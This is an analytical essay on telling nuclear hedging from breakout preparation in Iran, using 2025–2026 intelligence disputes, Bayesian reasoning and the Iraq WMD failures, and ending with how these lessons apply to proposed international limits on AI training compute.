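Senator Mark Warner asked Gabbard why she had left out the written passage, and suggested that she had omitted the parts that contradicted the president. She answered that time was running long and that she had skipped some portions. Lack of time might explain the omission, but it does not explain why she also read out a sentence about Iran's recovery that is not in the written statement.

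In the passage she skipped, her office had also written that the agencies were still watching for early signs of what Iran's leaders would decide about "authorizing a nuclear weapons program". They would hardly have done so if they believed that Iran had already authorized one.

It is possible to reconcile the three texts. Nuclear infrastructure includes tunnels and laboratories as well as centrifuges, so Iran could have been repairing some of it without restoring enrichment, and a government can intend to rebuild a plant without having started. The emphasis changed a great deal, though. The written statement was about what Iran had not done, and by the next day Gabbard was talking about what it wanted to do. (Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026) reports that she had already mentioned Iran's intention at the Senate hearing. The words are not in her opening statement there, so she may have used them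 while answering questions.)

None of this supports Trump's claim. He could have been right only if Iran had a nearly finished device and either a secret enrichment plant or a way to use its 60 percent uranium directly. Nobody has presented evidence for such a device. Grossi had no evidence of a bomb program, but his statement was weaker than it sounds. By March his inspectors had spent more than eight months without access to the bombed sites, so they had far fewer ways of finding such a program than in June 2025.

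CIA director John Ratcliffe gave the Senate more useful evidence about Iran's purpose. According to Al-Monitor, he said US intelligence showed that during the talks before the war, Iran had not been planning to give up its enriched uranium, but "quite the contrary." If so, the stockpile looks more like a weapons option than a bargaining chip. But Ratcliffe did not describe the intelligence in public, and a government that meant to trade the uranium might also have refused to give it up until it received a good offer.

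### What officials meant by "imminent"

Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned the day before the Senate hearing. He wrote in his resignation letter that Iran posed "no imminent threat". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the agencies had found an imminent nuclear threat, she replied that only the president could determine "what is and is not an imminent threat".

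Gabbard's answer is partly right. If "imminent" means near enough to justify a war, the president and Congress have to decide, because intelligence agencies have no special authority on when a country should fight. But "imminent" also means likely to happen soon, and intelligence agencies routinely estimate that. The Defense Intelligence Agency had done so for Iran's breakout time in May 2025. Trump had also given Congress a timeframe of two weeks, rather than a view about when war is justified. The agencies could have checked that timeframe against their own evidence, and Gabbard could have told the senators whether they agreed with it.

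An official might also call a threat imminent because the last good chance to stop it is about to pass. Ratcliffe told the Senate that Iran had been rebuilding its ballistic missiles at an "alarming" rate, faster than the United States could make interceptors. On that view, waiting would have made any later attack on the nuclear sites more dangerous, even if Iran was years from a bomb. This argument is serious, but it doesn't depend on evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. It also applies to almost any hedger that is improving its defenses, so a government that relies on it should say so instead of forecasting that a weapon is two weeks away.

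Rubio used the word much more narrowly that November. The Times of Israel's *US intel said to indicate Iran planning potential 'dirty bomb' attack* relays a CNN report about Iranian plans to attack officials in Washington with a conventional explosive laced with radioactive material, which would not cause a nuclear explosion. CNN's sources thought Iran was giving itself options rather than preparing an imminent attack, and US officials disagreed about whether the intelligence was credible. Rubio responded that there was no imminent threat, according to Israel National News' *Rubio dismisses Iranian 'dirty bomb' plot* (2026). In June 2025 he had dismissed the difference between having the means for a nuclear weapon and having decided to build one, but by November officials in the same government were treating a similar difference as important.

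### The July assessment of Mojtaba Khamenei

The attack of February 28 killed Ali Khamenei, whose intentions the agencies had been assessing for two decades. In July 2026 the New York Times reported that the agencies considered his son and successor, Mojtaba, more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been. NDTV's summary of the report adds that Mojtaba has not publicly supported nuclear weapons, but that US officials think he and the hardliners around him may want them.

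The officials cautioned that much of the intelligence about Mojtaba Khamenei's views came from before the war, some of it from intercepted communications. Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* reports that the agencies were interpreting this older material, not new intelligence gathered after he took power. A private remark by a supreme leader's son is evidence of his attitude, but weaker evidence of what he would order once he was responsible for the consequences. Because it predates the war, it also cannot show that the war changed his mind.

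Whether he could carry out such a wish is also uncertain. Officials told the Times that he did not yet have his father's authority, and he was badly injured in the war. Yeni Şafak's *Trump administration debates targeting top Iranian leaders to end war* notes that in late November he had not appeared in public since the strike. The officials also told the Times that Iran had not restarted its nuclear program.

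Some of the coverage omitted these qualifications. The agencies judged that Mojtaba Khamenei was more willing than his father to have a bomb, but Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported that he was actively pursuing a warhead for a long-range missile. A leader can favor having a bomb without having ordered anyone to build it, and the agencies had been most careful about this distinction since 2007.

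Gulf News also reports that American officials now believe the factions in favor of a nuclear deterrent have gained influence by arguing that only a bomb would prevent further attacks. If major decisions in Iran require a consensus, as Eisenstadt argued, a shift among the factions may matter more than one man's opinions, especially while his authority is weak.

### The centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain

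Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex about 2 kilometers south of the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran began work there in 2020, after an explosion badly damaged its centrifuge-assembly plant at Natanz. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the tunnels in the fall of 2025 (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges Into Pickaxe Mountain*). Experts estimate that the tunnels lie under 300 to 450 feet of solid rock and have room for several nuclear facilities.

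The most alarming interpretation is that Iran is building a secret plant, which bombs may not reach, to finish enriching its 60 percent uranium. According to i24NEWS's *Israel believes Iran moved nuclear centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, Iran says the site is for making and assembling centrifuges, not for enriching uranium.

*Israel believes Iran moved nuclear centrifuges to tunnel system under Pickaxe Mountain* (Lyn, 2026) quotes a third possibility from the Journal, that Iran may have put its surviving centrifuges there simply to protect them. A hedger would do this after losing its plants, but any government might move expensive machines underground after an air raid. Storage would also fit Gabbard's written statement that Iran had made no effort to rebuild enrichment, although Israel says the transfer happened several months before she submitted it.

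Even the transfer itself is uncertain. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security called it "plausible", and American officials described an attempt to move at least some centrifuges, whereas Israel spoke of thousands. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) reports that satellite images published that year show more road traffic around the site than ever before, but neither confirm nor rule out centrifuges inside. Israel also had a motive to stress the danger, because Netanyahu was trying to persuade Trump to resume full-scale attacks. That motive is a good reason to want corroboration, but not to assume that Israel was wrong.

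Trump has threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain without establishing what is in it. In July he said the United States would be hitting the area "pretty soon, and very heavily". On November 26 he named it as the first target if strikes resumed, while acknowledging that the Americans had seen no real activity there. Yeni Şafak, citing NBC News, reported that his options in late November included strikes on "nuclear enrichment sites at Pickaxe Mountain", but nobody outside Iran has been able to verify that the mountain contains any enrichment sites.

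A second underground site has begun to attract the same suspicion. On November 25 Albright's institute published images of the site, which lies midway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran has been building it unusually quickly since December 2025. According to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026), the institute wrote that the site's function "is not clear at this time" but that "a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out". That assessment is fair, because Iran has many hardened military sites and the images show little. Without inspectors, the same assessment would apply to many other Iranian tunnels.

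### Seventeen months without inspections

Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month. By November 13, 2026, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock for seventeen months. In a confidential report to member states that day, it wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency can no longer rule out diversion, but this is not a finding that Iran has diverted any material.

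Officials still quote a figure of about 440 kilograms of uranium, which is an estimate for the day Israel first attacked. Before the war, the agency could have checked the amount by weighing the cylinders. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still where it had been, near the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

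While visits, seals and records gave inspectors continuity of knowledge about the cylinders, the agency could report that none had left. If inspectors returned and found every cylinder, they could measure the contents and recover most of what they had known about that uranium. If some were missing, Iran could claim that bombs had destroyed or buried them, and inspectors might not be able to tell a wartime loss from a diversion. They have even less hope of accounting for the centrifuges, because they had already lost track of centrifuge production in 2021.

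Judging intent has become harder as a result. Before June 2025, a missing cylinder of 60 percent uranium would have been one of the clearest signs that Iran was preparing for breakout. Now Iran could move a cylinder without inspectors noticing, and if it has moved nothing, it cannot prove that without letting them back in.

Iran says it cannot do that under threat of attack. In the November report, the agency quotes Iran's complaint about "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president against its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and asked the agency to protect its confidential data. The agency promised to do so, The Times of Israel reports. Iran says it will resume full safeguards once "legal and actual conditions" allow. In a joint statement on November 18, Iran, China and Russia asked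 for an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats, and credible assurances that neither would recur (Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*).

The worry about targeting is reasonable, because an accurate report of where the uranium is would help both inspectors and anyone who wanted to bomb it. Iranian media, in a report translated by Al-Manar, also complained that IAEA warnings had come before each attack and that the attackers had tried to use them as a justification. The Board's non-compliance finding did come a day before Israel's first strike, but that timing doesn't show that the inspectors' findings were wrong.

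But the threats cannot explain all of Iran's secrecy. Since 2021, four years before the first attack, Iran has given the agency no access to Pickaxe Mountain and no information about its work there. American bombers have never hit the site. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into its bombed plants is still poor evidence of a bomb program, because a state with nothing to hide might also refuse.

Grossi has proposed starting with small technical steps. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) quotes his view that these could bring inspectors back and help build confidence for a wider agreement. Iran has allowed inspections at the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. These inspections do little to resolve the questions about the uranium enriched to 60 percent.

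### The referral to the Security Council

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes, but had put off a formal report. By September 2026, the agency complained of Iran's "continued refusal to engage" and said it could not verify the status of the closed-off facilities or the material in them. Russia, China and Niger voted against the 2026 resolution, and eight states abstained.

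Like the earlier finding, the referral did not depend on a judgment about intent. The Board told Iran to "urgently remedy its non-compliance" so that the agency could give assurance that no material had been diverted. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, replied that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian later said Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

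The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any resolution and have joined Iran in claiming that the referral "lacks a legal basis". In 2006 the Council responded to a similar report with binding demands and then sanctions. The process can establish that Iran is breaking its agreement, but it can no longer do much to enforce it while permanent members of the Council disagree.

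### Attacking a hedger or waiting for proof

Critics of the strikes argue that bombing a hedging state gives it a reason to build the weapon it had been putting off. Hedging makes sense only if stopping short of a bomb provides some safety, and Iran stopped short and was attacked twice. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing stronger. The reported gains of the pro-bomb factions are the best public evidence for this argument. The assessment of Mojtaba Khamenei is weaker evidence because his reported views predate the war. But it does point to another danger, that an attack can change a state's intentions by killing the person who had been restraining it. Ali Khamenei had apparently kept the weapons program suspended for more than twenty years.

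Supporters of the strikes reply that a government that waits for proof may get it too late. American agencies took about four years to learn that Iran had halted its program in 2003, and work on a device can take place in small buildings that nobody is watching. Nate Swanson, who handled Iran at the National Security Council under President Biden, called a covert breakout "the worst-case scenario" when discussing Pickaxe Mountain. "We don't know what Iran's intentions are", he said, but unlike the strikes' supporters, he concluded from this uncertainty that inspectors had to get into the site.

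Both sides can be right about the facts they emphasize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran if left alone has a 20 percent chance of deciding to build a bomb and an 80 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. If bombing halves its chance of success but doubles the chance that it tries, the risk is 0.4 × 0.4, which is still 16 percent. The attack would not have reduced the overall risk, though it might have caused some delay, and it would have brought the harm of a war that had killed 23 American service members by late November, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Slightly different numbers could support either side. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and officials on both sides have mostly argued as if only one of the two could change.

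The argument against waiting was strongest in June 2025. Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for ten weapons, it had working enrichment plants, and there was at least some intelligence about a team looking for a faster way to build a device. Even then, inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily and might have detected an early attempt to move the uranium. The strikes destroyed much of the enrichment program but also ended the inspections that could have provided that warning.

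In February 2026 the case was much weaker. The agencies had themselves written that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability, and they were still watching for signs of a decision about weapons. The unverified uranium was a real danger, but the first war had caused much of the uncertainty about it.

Nothing made public by late November 2026 shows that Iran's leaders have since ordered a bomb. That is some evidence against the claim that the attacks would lead Iran to build one right away, but it is weaker than it would have been two years earlier, because the inspectors who might have noticed the first steps are no longer there. Trump's threats against Pickaxe Mountain have made the inspectors less likely to return. Iran cites the threats as its reason for keeping inspectors out, and without them the United States cannot find out whether the mountain contains anything worth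 bombing.

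## How well any sign separates hedging from preparation

A sign helps distinguish hedging from preparation for breakout only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Much of the evidence that officials cited for attacking Iran would have looked the same in either case, so it could be true and frightening without helping anyone tell which Iran was doing.

### Putting numbers on a sign

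Bayes' rule is a theorem about how new evidence should change the odds. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, explains a simple form of it:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds, the odds of one hypothesis against another before the new evidence. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. R is the revised odds.

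Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is preparing for breakout and a 90 percent chance that it is hedging, so the prior odds of preparation are 1 to 9. (The probabilities in this and later examples are illustrative.) The analyst then sees the state do something that 90 percent of preparing states and 60 percent of hedging states would do. The likelihood ratio, L, is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so the revised odds are 1.5 to 9. The probability that the state is preparing is now 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 14 percent.

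| Evidence | Chance if preparing | Chance if hedging | L | Probability of preparation, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sign common to both | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| A sign rare among hedgers | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Silence, when monitoring would catch preparation half the time | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Silence, when monitoring would catch it one time in ten | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 9% |

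The rare sign is far more informative than the common one, even though half of all preparing states don't show it. The common sign hardly changes the probability that a state is preparing, because most hedgers also show it. It might well get more attention in practice, though, because nearly every preparing state shows it.

Silence can be weighed the same way. Under the table's assumption that monitoring never raises a false alarm, a hedging state always produces silence. Finding nothing is mildly reassuring if the monitoring is good and almost uninformative if it is poor. Ten poor searches would bring the 10 percent down to about 4 percent, but only if each had an independent chance of success. If the state has hidden the work where none of the searchers look, later searches add no information. If nobody is looking, L is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent.

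In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick applied the theorem to strategic warning, where analysts judge whether an attack is imminent. Zlotnick suggested testing it by replaying old crises using only the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome. Analysts who tried the method on the Middle East reported in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that it had worked less well there than in their two other studies, and they had reservations about it.

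Nobody has a large enough sample of hedging states to count how many do a given thing, so the percentages are guesses. Many intelligence officers have avoided such figures. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst, recalled "a real injunction that no one should ever use numbers to explain probability" in an interview carried by WUSF (2014). Words can also be misunderstood. According to a British inquiry into the Iraq intelligence, officials thought "likely" and "probable" meant subtly different things, while the analysts used them interchangeably. Even a rough numerical guess helps, because the analyst has to ask how often a hedger would do the same thing.

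### Repetition, concealment and forgery

Suppose an analyst sees a 10 percent chance that a state is preparing rather than hedging. A report that is three times as likely if the state is preparing than if it is hedging raises that estimate to 25 percent. Two more such reports from independent sources raise it to 75 percent. But if all three reports come from one informant, the estimate should still be 25 percent.

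American analysts made this mistake before the Iraq war. Virtually all their information about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed in 2004, adds that daily briefings on one topic seem to confirm each other even when they all rely on a single source. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) found that analysts also overcounted their sources because they received only a generic description of each one, which could vary from one report to the next.

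Jervis defends adding up weak reports, provided that each has some chance of being correct, but he objects to circular checking. Some of the officers who passed on Curveball's reports believed that analysts could vouch for him by checking whether his story fit the other evidence, but he may have made it fit by searching the Internet.

Concealment is easy to overrate as a sign of preparation because it looks like guilt. In November 2004 the IAEA described Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement as a "pattern of concealment", as Treverton notes. But if 95 percent of preparing states conceal their work and 80 percent of hedging states do, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, and seeing concealment raises a 10 percent probability of preparation to only about 12 percent. In Iraq's case, many analysts thought that buying through front companies pointed to forbidden weapons, although Iraq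 typically bought legitimate goods that way too.

A worse mistake is to treat a failure to find anything as proof of skilful hiding, because then no search can show analysts that they are wrong. If finding a weapons plant would raise the probability of a program, then searching for one and not finding it must lower that probability, at least slightly. Jervis quotes a CIA memo that contains the opposite inference, that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors for Iraq's biological weapons units "indicate they are well hidden".

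The risk of forgery limits the value of even the best sign. Suppose spies would obtain a written order to build a bomb in 20 percent of preparing states and, through some misunderstanding, in 0.1 percent of hedging ones. Such an order is 200 times as likely to turn up in a preparing state, so finding one would raise the probability that a state is preparing from 10 percent to about 96 percent. Now add a 2 percent chance, for either kind of state, that someone has planted a forged order. The ratio falls from 200 to about 10, and the probability after finding the order falls to 53 percent. A small chance of forgery therefore matters most for documents that would otherwise be the strongest evidence. This is why the counterintelligence checks behind the 2007 estimate on Iran were worth the delay, and why the dispute over the seized archive affects more than the few pages in doubt.

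### When a probability is high enough to act on

Even a perfectly calculated probability does not tell a government what to do. Let p be the probability that a state is preparing for breakout. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is acting against a state that was only hedging, and M the cost of a missed case, which is waiting while a state prepares. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

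p > F ÷ (F + M)

Two governments could share all their intelligence, agree that there is a 14 percent chance a country is preparing to build a bomb rather than hedging, and still disagree about whether to act. Suppose one is within range of the bomb and thinks a missed case would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold for acting is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent, so it acts. The other thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so its threshold is 50 percent and it waits.

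M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If bombing would work half the time, the first government has to halve M, which raises its threshold to about 18 percent, so it should wait too. The threshold also depends on the action. Demanding an inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it can be reasonable at a probability that would not justify a war. The formula treats the choice as final, although a government that waits may learn more. It also leaves out the possibility that an attack makes a hedger decide to build.

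The attacks of September 11, 2001, seem to have lowered the American threshold. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, writes that the attacks made the United States and Britain less tolerant of risk and drew attention to unlikely but catastrophic events. He also concludes that leaders misled the public less about the danger they saw in Iraq than about its timing, presenting a long-term fear as a near threat. A government with a low threshold will often be tempted to do this, since it is harder to persuade the public that a small risk is unacceptable than that a threat is imminent.

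### Two opposite errors on Iraq

Iraq is a useful test of the method because American intelligence got it wrong in both directions. In November 1990, analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned from defectors and other sources that the program had gone "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". Iraq had been pursuing a wide range of enrichment technologies. The analysts had assumed they would probably detect such a program, but Iraq was successfully hiding it.

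The agencies were then determined not to be fooled again. According to the WMD Commission, they were still fairly careful for most of the next decade. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a weapon, but admitted that they did not know whether that period had begun. UN inspectors left in 1998, and as late as December 2000 the agencies saw no major steps towards restarting the nuclear program.

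In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. In the estimate of October 2002, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" and judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the invasion, found that Iraq had not tried to restart the program after 1991, and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

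All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used to enrich uranium, and many analysts gave that agreement too much weight. They needed to compare how well the tubes suited each use. The alloy and dimensions matched those of an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. A centrifuge built from them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of Iraq's prewar prototype, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make uranium for one bomb a year. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

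Knowing what the tubes were for also did not settle whether Iraq had a nuclear program. A country secretly rebuilding its centrifuges would still need rockets, so an order for rocket tubes is about equally likely with or without a nuclear program, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The Energy Department's analysts were right about the tubes but wrongly agreed that Iraq had restarted its program. They cited purchases of magnets and balancing machines, efforts to reassemble nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The machines were dual-use, and the agencies later withdrew the reporting on uranium from Niger because it was based on forged documents.

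The commission blamed poor analysis and thin intelligence, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgments. Cirincione (2005) objected that the commission's own report contained such evidence, including two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" about Curveball. The objection is serious, because analysts who see colleagues removed may change their judgments without being told to. But political pressure is unlikely to be the main explanation. As Jervis points out, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs, and American analysts resisted strong pressure to link Saddam Hussein to the September 11 attacks.

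### Why the wrong answer was plausible

Jervis argues that the conclusion about Iraq made sense. Saddam had pursued nuclear weapons before and had used chemical ones. He still had the money, the technicians and a smuggling network. He obstructed inspectors even though doing so hurt him badly, and nobody could think of another reason why he would.

Saddam apparently wanted Iran and his domestic enemies to believe that he had such weapons, but he also needed to convince the United States that he did not. Some of his scientists failed to account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. Jervis notes that nobody, not even the war's opponents, proposed anything close to these explanations before the war, and he doubts that anyone would have believed them.

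In terms of Bayes' rule, the analysts started with high prior odds. With a prior of 80 percent, even a weak sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability to 86 percent. With a prior of 10 percent, the same sign raises it to only 14 percent. An official who sees only the 86 percent figure may assume that it comes from new evidence, when most of it came from Saddam's reputation. Jervis thinks the central analytical error was failing to notice or explain how far the analysts were relying on plausibility, not the reliance itself. He remarks that analysts would have read the same ambiguous orders to remove traces of weapons quite differently if they had been intercepted in Canada.

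Analysts assessing Iraq's weapons programs also neglected the absence of evidence that they should have seen if the programs were active. A centrifuge program needs many components besides tubes, and there was no sign that Iraq was seeking them. Mobile plants for biological weapons would have needed safety measures, which were also missing. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, had told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks, but this played little part in the later assessments.

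Jervis thinks that even careful analysts would have concluded that Iraq probably had active programs, though with much less certainty. The commission thought analysts could have come much closer to the truth. The commission has the better argument about the tubes, because the question was technical and the facts were available. Jervis is more convincing about Iraq's weapons as a whole, up to the autumn of 2002.

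Jervis doesn't extend this defense to the following winter. UN inspectors returned, visited suspect sites, and found nothing at what was supposed to be a key biological weapons facility. They did not have time to follow every lead, but finding nothing inside the buildings was stronger evidence than seeing nothing from satellites. Even so, neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates. Jervis suspects that American intelligence officers had realized by the end of 2002 that the war would happen whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious work on the question. He says the same explanation is possible for Britain, but cautions that being plausible doesn't make it true.

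### Ranking the evidence on Iran

The Arms Control Association reported that the commission acknowledged US intelligence on Iran was not much better than it had been on Iraq. The table ranks the kinds of evidence on Iran by how well each, if genuine, would distinguish preparation for breakout from hedging. The ranking is a judgment, and the differences between entries in the lower half are small.

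| Rank | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An order to build weapons, with a budget and a deadline | A state that has given such an order is no longer hedging |
| 2 | Moving 60 percent uranium out of monitored stores, or making metal from it | Under inspection, a hedger would risk an attack for little gain |
| 3 | Coordinated, full-scale tests of a device | A hedger can keep up its skills with calculations and small experiments |
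| 4 | A secret enrichment plant | It cannot deter or win concessions while secret, but a hedger may want a reserve in case of bombing |
| 5 | Keeping a weapons team and its records together | Both need them, though a hedger could manage with less |
| 6 | A large 60 percent stock and a short breakout time | A hedger wants these too, and a preparer may avoid storing uranium where inspectors can count it |
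| 7 | Buying or developing dual-use items | Civil industry and conventional forces also use them |
| 8 | Hiding work and refusing access | Hedgers hide things too, and states also protect ordinary military secrets |
| 9 | Leaders' public statements | Both kinds of state would deny wanting a bomb, and denials are cheap |
| 10 | Ballistic missiles | Iran developed them both before and after it halted the Amad plan |

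In Iran's case, the signs that better separate hedging from preparation often rest on less reliable evidence. The public evidence for an order comes mainly from an archive that Israel seized and selected, and it concerns the years before 2004. The stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is the best-measured evidence, but it ranks only sixth at separating the two hypotheses. Officials used it as proof of preparation, but even a precise measurement of the stock does little to rule out hedging.

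Fordow before its 2009 exposure belongs in fourth place, the detonators in seventh, and the renovation at Parchin in eighth. The detonators would rank higher if the question were only whether Iran had once worked on a bomb.

Iraq's experience is a reason to keep the fifth item low. In 2002, American analysts cited Iraq's efforts to retain and regroup its nuclear scientists as a sign that the nuclear program had restarted. Saddam had raised their salaries in the late 1990s, and some of their new jobs preserved useful skills, but the Iraq Survey Group found no weapons program. Iran's employment of former Amad engineers at SPND could be equally misleading. Iraq's case shows that a government can keep its experts for years without having them build a bomb, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

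War can also weaken a sign. Suppose that, while inspectors are still visiting, half of preparing states would move a cylinder of 60 percent uranium and only 5 percent of hedging states would, a ratio of 10. After bombers have struck the storage sites, hedging states have an excellent reason to move their uranium too. If 40 percent of them would do so, the ratio drops to 1.25, and a missing cylinder raises a 10 percent probability of preparation to only about 12 percent. Making metal from the uranium would still be a strong sign, because no state needs to do that to protect it from bombs.

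Several signs appearing together would be stronger evidence of preparation than any one alone. A state preparing to build a weapon needs the uranium, the device and the means of delivery to be ready at about the same time, while a hedger can leave at least one of them unfinished for years. If Iran started casting uranium metal, tested a complete implosion system and began fitting a new payload to a missile, all within a few months, few hedging strategies would explain the timing. Analysts would still have to check that the reports came from different sources.

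The absence of some signs on the list is also more informative than the absence of others. Until inspectors lost access in June 2025, finding the 60 percent uranium in place gave them good evidence that Iran was not using it for a bomb at that moment. Finding no sign of an order to build a bomb, or of work on a device, was always weaker evidence.

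## Signs of hedging and of breakout under an AI compute limit

No binding international limit on AI training compute was in force in late November 2026. Nobody has yet had to judge whether a state was hedging under one, and for now the lessons from Iran apply only to proposed limits.

The leading AI powers were still far from agreeing on such a limit. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He met President Xi Jinping of China later that day, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safety rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds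 that they want humans involved in any major military operation. As these reports describe them, neither commitment caps training.

The two governments had also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both countries would have reason to hedge even after signing a limit, the United States to protect its lead and China to keep its chance of catching up.

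### The limits that researchers have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the more detailed agreements that researchers have proposed. Nearly all of them rely on controlling the specialized chips that train AI models. Seven would put inspectors on site, four would require official approval before large training runs, and only two would cap chip production.

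A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty with specific numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

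| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training below those bans | Above 10^22 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Chips in one place or network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the main ban slightly below the level of leading models in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By that August, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ban. Many had released their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which allow others to run it. The lower ceiling on further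 training is meant to stop anyone from turning those old models into much more capable ones.

The draft would let a state own any number of chips if it declared them and accepted monitoring, unless the coalition chose to cap production. A state could therefore lawfully hold enough hardware to break the training limit many times over. Iran is in much the same position under the NPT, which sets no ceiling on enrichment capacity.

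### How long a breakout would take

Suppose a government has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed. The time needed for a training run is:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

For a run of 10^26 operations:

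10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same chips would reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, and the ceiling on further training of old models in 42 minutes. A government could therefore exceed the legal limit overnight, whereas in May 2025 US intelligence thought Iran would need a few days to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

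A state could exceed the draft's compute limits without building a dangerous AI system. The draft sets its limits below the level expected to be dangerous, and the true danger point might be 10^26 operations or far higher. Nuclear planners know roughly how much material a bomb takes, even if experts dispute the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms. AI planners have no such figure, so they can calculate how long a state would need to exceed the limits, but not how long it would need to build the kind of system the limits are meant to prevent.

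The calculation also leaves out the work before and after the run. Engineers have to gather data, write and test the code, recover from failed runs, and then refine the model and find out what it can do. Estimates of Iran's breakout time similarly omitted weaponization. How long the omitted work would take depends partly on how much of it a state had already done as permitted research.

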